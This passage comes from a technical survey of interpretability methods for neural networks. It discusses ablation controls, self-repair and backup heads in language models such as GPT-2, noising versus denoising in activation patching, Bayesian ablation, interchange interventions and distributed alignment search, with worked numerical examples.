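The random components should match the chosen ones in more than number. Zero ablation changes highly active units the most, so ablating a control set of mostly inactive units can do less damage simply because it changes the network less. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) added a comparison with the units least active during the task. This tests whether the ranking of units is meaningful, but it doesn't control for activity. To do that, the control units should be as active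 as the chosen ones but not selective for the task.

Another useful check is to remove the component set in stages. Damage should grow with the share removed. Removing the chosen units should already do more damage than removing random ones when the share is small, because removing enough of any network breaks everything it does.

Some cells in a large grid will also look significant by chance. With 20 components and 10 tasks there are 200 comparisons, and about ten of them will pass a 5% significance test even if no component has any effect. Researchers can guard against this by writing down their predictions first. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, registered its grid and main predictions in advance and labelled later analyses as post hoc. It then repeated 102 cells on a second collection of text. One finding, about newline tokens, held only for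 the first collection.

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a stricter procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Predict: derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, record it before generating any test data, and test it on networks that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
2. Intervene: change the mechanism by graded amounts, with controls, and report the size of the effects.
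3. Validate: check that the claim still holds under unfamiliar conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. All 393 controlled interventions on the mechanism had the predicted disruptive effect. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds that Bugaud had set in advance, so the procedure can reject claims. The procedure is much harder to apply to large language models, because nobody can train 300 new ones for a test. Researchers would have to hold back existing models from other families for testing instead.

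### Induction heads against random heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, attending to the token that followed it, and copying that token as its prediction. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such heads can handle patterns for which simple copying gives the wrong prediction.

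They built sequences by shuffling and repeating short chunks of tokens. If one chunk is "b c a" and another is "c b a", then *c* is followed by *a* in the first and by *b* in the second, so the model has to identify the current chunk to predict the next token. In one version of the task, a sequence contained four different orderings of the same eight tokens, with each ordering repeated eight times.

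Saanum and colleagues identified the induction heads separately, by feeding each model a string of random tokens twice and looking for heads that attended where an ideal induction head would. They then zeroed the output of all these heads in three Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in the model with 3 billion. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had a small or negligible effect.

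In layer 13 of the middle-sized model, they also ablated a single head that makes each token attend to the one before it, and observed the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right kind of chunk. This is better evidence of a specific function than the large drop from removing every induction head, because one ability survived while a closely related one failed.

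The random control makes it unlikely that the models failed merely because they had lost some heads. However, these ablations measured performance only on the artificial sequences, so they don't show which other abilities would have survived. They also don't show that a network couldn't learn the task without induction heads, which would have to be tested by retraining.

### When the damage misses its target

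Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether erasing a concept, instead of a component, causes specific damage. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). They passed the images through five image networks, and linear classifiers predicted either the class name or a single concept from the activations.

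Lovering and Pavlick erased one kind of concept at a time using the first round of iterative nullspace projection, the method from *Amnesic Probing*. Erasing layout, for example, should reduce the layout classifier to chance accuracy (33%) but leave the shape and stroke classifiers above 75%. The networks largely passed this test, although Lovering and Pavlick say the 75% threshold is arbitrary.

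They then tested the class names. Without layout information, the classifier should confuse "dax" with "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but still distinguish "dax" from "blick", which has a different shape. All five networks failed this test because the predicted names were still correct about layout far more often than chance. Further rounds of erasure lowered accuracy for every concept, so the damage was either too small or not specific to layout.

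Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the name classifier may use a separate representation of the whole combination, such as "horizontal oval", rather than its parts. They also say that the erasure may have been flawed. Some information about layout must have survived, because the name classifier receives only the erased activation and was still right about layout more often than chance. This is not surprising after a single round of erasure. The experiment shows that the name classifier did not depend on the part of the activation that the concept classifiers use, but it doesn't rule out that layout influences the names.

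### Language-selective units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long. For every unit at the output of every layer, they calculated a t-value, which is the difference between the unit's average responses to the two kinds of text divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They called the units with the highest t-values the "language network". In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

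One study set selected units to zero in ten models, between 0.125% and 1% of each model's units, and compared the results with zeroing three random sets per model. On three language benchmarks, removing the selected 0.125% had a large effect (Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.8), while removing random units had a small one (0.1). With the selected 1% removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". With random units removed instead, it correctly continued "jumps over the lazy dog".

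These experiments include a random control and graded removal, but removing the language units also impairs other tasks. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. These units resemble component C in the grid above. The same method found units specialised for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and units specialised for reasoning about beliefs in four of ten.

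In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suspect that the damage has little to do with language. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and just storing those values less precisely can cripple a model. If the method happens to select these outliers, setting them to zero would be disastrous whatever their function. This objection is plausible, but they overlook that a t-value accounts for variability, so a neuron doesn't score highly just because its values are large. An outlier that reliably responds more to sentences would still be selected, however, while a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including it. Comparisons with random sets matched for activation size would help test whether outliers explain the damage.

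Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models, each preserving at least 85% of the model's performance on its task. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five required other abilities, such as recalling capital cities. The median overlap, where 1 means identical connections, was 0.15 between two circuits for form and 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for another ability, which gives little support to the idea of a single language network. But when they ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits for form did better on other tasks about form, and the remaining circuits did better on one another's tasks. Whether language appears separate therefore depends on whether circuits are compared by their connections or by how well they perform each other's tasks.

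### Does double dissociation prove separate modules?

Neuropsychologists have often inferred from a double dissociation that the mind has a separate module for each task. In one such dissociation, a brain-damaged patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a neural network that produced a similar double dissociation even though it had no component for either kind of word.

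As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to read 40 words by linking their spelling to features of their meaning, and their meaning to their sound. Concrete words had more of these features than abstract ones. Damaging the connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words. Damaging the connections to "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on the correct meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage at either site could also produce the opposite deficit.

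Malharin and colleagues found much the same in a simpler network. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most copies then did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units led only to worse performance on concrete words. They counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Still, anyone who saw only two copies with opposite deficits might wrongly infer two modules. Plaut raises the same concern about studies of single patients. Network researchers can avoid this mistake by repeating a lesion many times and reporting all the results.

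Bullinaria's first reply is that he and Nick Chater had found that double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew. In a small network, losing one unit can change the output in any direction, so each unit behaves like a separate module. His second reply, to Plaut's case, is that the two damage sites contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and that the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the sites modules. But he accepts that a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

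Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although even a single dissociation can rule out any model that cannot reproduce it. Shallice had already listed systems without modules that can show double dissociations, including topographic maps. Damage to opposite ends of a map of the visual field affects vision on opposite sides, even if no boundary divides the map.

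Researchers can therefore still use a double dissociation to test whether a component matters equally for every task, because it shows that two tasks depend on two components to different degrees. Claiming that each component is a module requires further evidence about how the network is organised.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Removing a component can also cause very specific damage even when the component's function doesn't match the task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

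Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs form a perfect double dissociation, but that doesn't make the first a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happens to need and the other doesn't. Jonas and Kording add that the pattern probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

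The games are poor tests because they differ in many ways and whether a game starts is a crude measure of damage. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, perhaps by making the chip repeat the same calculation at every step. Researchers can come much closer to this with a language model, because they can write tasks that differ in a single requirement. After "The keys to the cabinet", choosing between "is" and "are" depends on "keys" being plural, but choosing between "will" and "would" does not. A component that represents grammatical number should matter for the first choice and make little difference to the second.

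## Redundancy and compensation: when removal gives the wrong measure

Ablating components one at a time can give a badly wrong measure of a component's importance if other components do the same job or change what they do once it is gone. Two toy circuits illustrate this. Each has two components, *a* and *b*, which both equal 1 on some input, and ablation sets a component to 0.

| Output | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
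|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of *a* and *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The smaller of *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first circuit, either component alone can keep the output at 1, so ablating just one has no effect. In the second, the output requires both, so ablating either one removes the whole output, and the two single effects add up to twice the joint effect. The table's entries are all correct, but it is a mistake to read a zero as "not involved" or to add effects that overlap.

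### Total, direct and indirect effects

The first circuit can also be written as *a* + *r*, where *r* = max(0, *b* − *a*) is a later component that supplies whatever *a* lacks. Normally *r* is 0. When a researcher removes *a*, *r* rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Three quantities describe this:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher changes a component and lets everything after it respond. Here it is 0.
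- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value. Here it is −1, because *r* stays at 0.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original value but the later ones take the values they would have had after the ablation. Here it is +1.

The second circuit can be written as *a* − max(0, *a* − *b*). Removing *a* has a direct effect of −1 and no indirect effect. Removing *b* has an indirect effect of −1 and no direct effect, because *b* reaches the output only through the subtracted term. In both circuits the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a network with nonlinear later steps they don't always.

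An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. This can be near zero even when the component's direct effect is large, if later components change their output to offset it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for such responses in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token it ranked most likely. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

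They measured a layer's total effect by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model turns the final stream into logits by normalising its size and multiplying it by a matrix. They measured the layer's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the logit by itself, by applying the same conversion to its output alone, with the normalising factor fixed.

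McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Some late MLP layers that normally lower this logit also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper calls the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect.

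Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair when they ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

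Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* and *S*′ are the factors before and after the ablation, then for a head whose output reaches only the final stream

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

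Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case comes from indirect object identification, the names task on which Li and Janson tested optimal ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and proposed a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

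1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Induction heads and previous token heads help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest they may help the model avoid confident mistakes. They also found eight backup name movers, some of which copy the right name mainly when the regular name movers are removed.

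Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups matter. On their prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their usual outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps to sustain the behaviour and is not a by-product of the ablation.

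### Why networks repair themselves

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody deletes a model's heads while it is in use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the names task increased self-repair of one name mover, and suggests dropout as part of the reason but doesn't test this. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that keep working when this happens.

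In other explanations, self-repair is a side effect of ordinary processing. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that successive layers refine a shared estimate of the answer. Later layers would then correct any remaining error, including one a researcher has introduced.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without intervention. The cancellation developed during pretraining, and it grew or shrank with the previous layer's output. Removing a layer would leave the next one with less to cancel, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the cancellation can't explain its backup heads.

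Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate are counterweights, which oppose an earlier component all the time. When a researcher removes that component, the opposition eases. A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the earlier signal gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. They set its strength λ to +1 for the normal value, −1 for the value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 for the midpoint. A later part's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

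E(λ) = own + γλ

The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as the counterweight account predicts. Lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

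This is the most specific account so far, but its main evidence comes from one task and from parts chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2's names circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. If the account is right, the amount of apparent repair also depends on the replacement value, because zero, mean and random replacements each shift the signal by a different amount on each prompt.

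### Interaction effects

Researchers can measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network even without knowing the mechanism. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate already includes this dependence, though researchers usually don't notice.

Take a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. The component's activation can come from either prompt, and so can the input to the rest of the network. This gives four possible runs, with outputs labelled Y:

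| | Component from clean prompt | Component from corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of network on clean prompt | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Rest of network on corrupted prompt | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

The usual method, called noising, runs the clean prompt, inserts the corrupted activation and records the loss:

N = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

Denoising does the reverse. It runs the corrupted prompt, inserts the clean activation and records the gain:

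D = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

N − D = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = I

so N = D + I, where I is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call N the natural indirect effect and D the pure indirect effect. "Indirect" here refers to the prompt's effect on the output by way of the component, whereas McGrath and colleagues use the word for a component's effect by way of later ones.

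Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the circuit outputs the larger value, restoring *a* alone raises the output by 1, but corrupting *a* alone does nothing. So D = 1, N = 0 and I = −1, and noising fails to detect *a*. If the circuit outputs the smaller value, D = 0, N = 1 and I = +1, and noising attributes the full output to *a* even though the output also needs *b*.

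The interaction is small under conditions that a researcher can partly control. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|I| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

where δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, δ_B is how far it moves the rest of the residual stream at that point, and C is the greatest curvature of the later computation. If the later computation simply adds the two changes, I is exactly zero. If the two prompts are nearly identical, both changes tend to be small.

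In GPT-2 small, N and D ranked the attention heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differed in one word (rank correlation 0.996). On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. Closely matched prompts are not always better, however, because swapping the names still leaves one name repeated and so hides the heads that detect repetition.

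With unrelated names, the two estimates disagree for some of the most important heads in GPT-2 small. In the table, "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, and each effect is the change in the margin between the right and wrong names.

| Head | Role | Denoising (D) | Interaction (I) | Noising (N) | Rank by D | Rank by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
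| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Noising makes name mover 9.6 look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model. Denoising correctly ranks the name movers at the top, but it misses S-inhibition head 8.6, because steering attention away from a repeated name helps only when the other heads are processing a prompt that has one. Switching estimates therefore doesn't solve the problem, but reporting both shows which heads depend heavily on the rest of the network.

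Measuring both for every head still doesn't predict what happens when a researcher removes several heads at once. The joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. For a pair, the cross-interaction is

X(A, B) = N(A, B) − N(A) − N(B)

The damage from ablating both components, minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, is +1 in the circuit that outputs the larger value and −1 in the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example in GPT-2's early MLP layers, on a task about which years can come after a given year. The damage was 0.374 from ablating MLP 1 and 0.517 from ablating MLP 2, but 1.107 from ablating both. This is more than the sum of 0.891, so the two layers partly compensate for each other.

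Cross-interactions also suggest that the label "backup" covers more than one mechanism. For three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, removal had about the same effect with or without the name movers present. Head 11.2 changed the most among the eight backups. Removing it raised the margin by 0.36 with the name movers in place but lowered it by 0.24 once they were gone, as would be expected if the head offsets the name movers' effect. Head 10.2 was closer to the usual picture of a backup, since removing it lowered the margin by only 0.05 with the name movers present and by 0.31 without them.

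### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ablate components together, but *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing only pairs reduces this to 10,296, but pairs aren't enough if three heads carry the same information, because removing any two leaves the third.

A researcher who already knows some important components can search for their backups with far fewer runs. Gong and colleagues remove the known set first, then ablate each remaining candidate and check whether its effect has grown. The number of runs rises only in proportion to the number of candidates. They prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact network can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component, so finding such backups reliably requires removing other components too.

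With the name movers removed, their method scored a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time. The best method that left the name movers in place managed 66.5%, where 50% is chance. This comparison favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Tests that don't use those labels are more informative. In one, freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest removed 0.90 of the margin after the name movers were gone, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But across four kinds of mechanism, the method's scores correlated only weakly with the measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also needs a known set to start from.

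Bayesian ablation requires no such starting point. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, describe each ablation as a mask *m*, a list with a 1 for every unit kept and a 0 for every unit set to zero. Instead of measuring how well the network does under one mask, they work out which masks are likely given that the network succeeds at task *t*:

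P(m | t, correct) ∝ p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the network's performance under that mask. A mask that leaves performance at 95% gets 19 times the weight of one that leaves it at 50%. A unit that the task needs is then almost always present, a harmful one is almost always absent, and an irrelevant one is present half the time.

In the circuit that outputs the larger value, the method detects redundancy that single ablations miss. Three masks preserve the output: those that keep both components, only *a*, or only *b*. If these three get equal weight and the fourth, which removes both, gets none, each component is present in two thirds of the successful masks, compared with the half expected of an irrelevant unit. This difference shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five interchangeable components, each is present in 16 of 31 successful masks, or 52%. To find redundancy on that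 scale, a researcher has to check which combinations are missing from the distribution as well as each unit's average.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals, with each of 36 kinds of feature as a separate task. They masked a layer of 24 units, which gives 16.8 million possible masks, and calculating their exact distribution took nearly 100 GPU-hours. They also trained a generative flow network to build masks one unit at a time, producing each mask with probability proportional to its weight. This took about 1% of the computation and matched the exact distribution closely, with small but statistically significant errors.

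How well the method handles redundancy is largely untested. In this network, dependencies between units accounted for only 4.6% of the uncertainty about the masks, so there was little redundancy to find. Nam and colleagues also warn that the second network becomes harder to train as the number of units grows. Masked units are set to zero, so the choice of replacement value matters here too.

### What a null result shows

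If removing a component changes nothing, the network may not use it, as with the neuron h₁ in the digit-adding network, whose output weight is zero. But another component may carry the same information, or later components may have made up for the loss. Similarly, all three Atari games could still start after the removal of any one of 1,565 transistors, but the experiment never removed two at once, so it could not rule out that one transistor made up for the loss of another.

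Further measurements can help explain why removing a component has little effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect points to compensation, and freezing the later components tests whether they are compensating. An effect that appears only when other components are also removed points to redundancy. Finding no effect in any of these tests is much better evidence that the component is unused than finding none when it is removed alone, but only for the behaviour, inputs and combinations of components tested.

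A truly dormant backup contributes nothing to the intact network's answer, so by Harding's criterion of use it doesn't represent the name on that run. But it would still matter to anyone trying to delete a behaviour by removing the heads that normally produce it.

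## Patching: moving a component's state from one input to another

Ablating a component tests whether it matters. Patching can also test what information the rest of the network gets from its state, because the researcher can predict how the output should change. If a component represents grammatical number, giving it the state it had on "The key to the cabinet" should make the model continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". A component that helps the model process text without representing number would have much the same state on both inputs, so the model would still continue with "are" after patching, even though ablating the component might ruin the model's grammar.

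The choice of prompts determines what a patch tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies those that track the language of the prompt. An ablation could disturb both at once. But patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal a component that signals the answer is a country.

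### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its saved clean activation.

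They recommend comparing the runs by logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. If the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 4/5, or 0.8.

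Measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide components that work against the right answer, such as head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2's names task. After corruption, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold Zhang and Nanda had set for counting a head as important. They detected both negative heads when they used logit difference.

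Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference also has a weakness. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like a partial recovery. They recommend checking each answer's score separately.

The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the key words instead of swapping them for similar words. In a factual recall task, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as the peak from word swaps. On the names task, noise seemed to break the mechanism under study. The name mover heads normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full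 logit difference after a word swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps wherever possible.

Even with word swaps, the results depend on which words change. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, they detected all three with nearly every version of the method.

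### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above is denoising, which tests whether a component's clean state is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising tests whether that state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Because components interact, neither result implies the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising identifies both. Denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron fully restores the completion.

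A neuron's clean activation already contains the results of earlier steps, so restoring the clean output by patching in that activation doesn't show that the neuron performs the whole computation. In the extreme case, replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer with its clean values always restores the clean output, whatever mechanism produced it. Evidence of sufficiency is therefore more informative when the patch is small and much of the computation comes after it.

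### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention makes the prediction explicit. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named variable and proposes that a certain component represents that variable. They then run the network on a target input, but replace the component's state with the state it has on a second input, the source. The researcher makes the same replacement to the variable in the algorithm and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

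In two-digit addition, the algorithm sets the carry to 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and to 0 otherwise, then adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. Suppose the target is 12 + 23 = 35, which has a carry of 0, and the source is 17 + 25 = 42, which has a carry of 1. Running the algorithm on the target with the source's carry gives 45. If a component of the network holds the carry, patching its state from the source into the target run should also change the network's answer from 35 to 45.

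This is strong evidence because 45 is not the answer to either sum, so the network can't have produced it by copying the source's answer. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

| What the component carries | Answer with source 17 + 25 | Answer with source 38 + 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 35 | 35 |
| The carry | 45 | 45 |
| The ones digit of the answer | 32 | 34 |
| The carry and the ones digit | 42 | 44 |
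| The whole answer | 42 | 84 |

Of the two sources, only the second can distinguish between the last two hypotheses. A source without a carry, such as 31 + 46, is a further check, since patching from it should leave the answer at 35.

One pair of sums proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs, with target *t* and source *s*, for which

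M(t; do(h := h(s))) = A(t; do(X := X(s)))

where M is the network, *h* the component, A the algorithm and X the variable.

This score reveals the useless neuron in the digit-adding network described earlier. In Stanford AI Lab's example, the target is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). An algorithm that adds the first two digits and then the third should output 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 after the swap. But patching h₁, the neuron that holds the sum of the first two digits, leaves the network's output at 9. A network can therefore get every ordinary input right and still fail the interchange test.

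The score also needs a baseline. If the source and target have the same carry in half the pairs, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a component that does nothing scores 50%. It is safer to report separate scores for pairs where patching should change the answer and pairs where it should not.

### Distributed alignment search

So far, the researcher has picked the component, such as a neuron, in advance. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make a correct hypothesis look false.

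Their example is a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

- h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
- h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ represents the first input, and patches h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the target (0, 1). If the researcher is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the result is −0.26 and the network outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input. Patching the first coordinate then gives a result of 0.08, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

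Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation automatically. It starts with a random rotation and performs interchange interventions on a chosen number of the rotated coordinates. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The new activation is

h′ = h(t) + P(h(s) − h(t))

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace. For a single direction, this is much like the concept erasure described earlier, but it inserts the source's value along that direction instead of zero. The researcher has to choose the size of the subspace, though a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that as well.

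Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes two pairs of items and outputs "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. They found a subspace for the two intermediate comparisons that scored 100%. They also scored 100% on a language task with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

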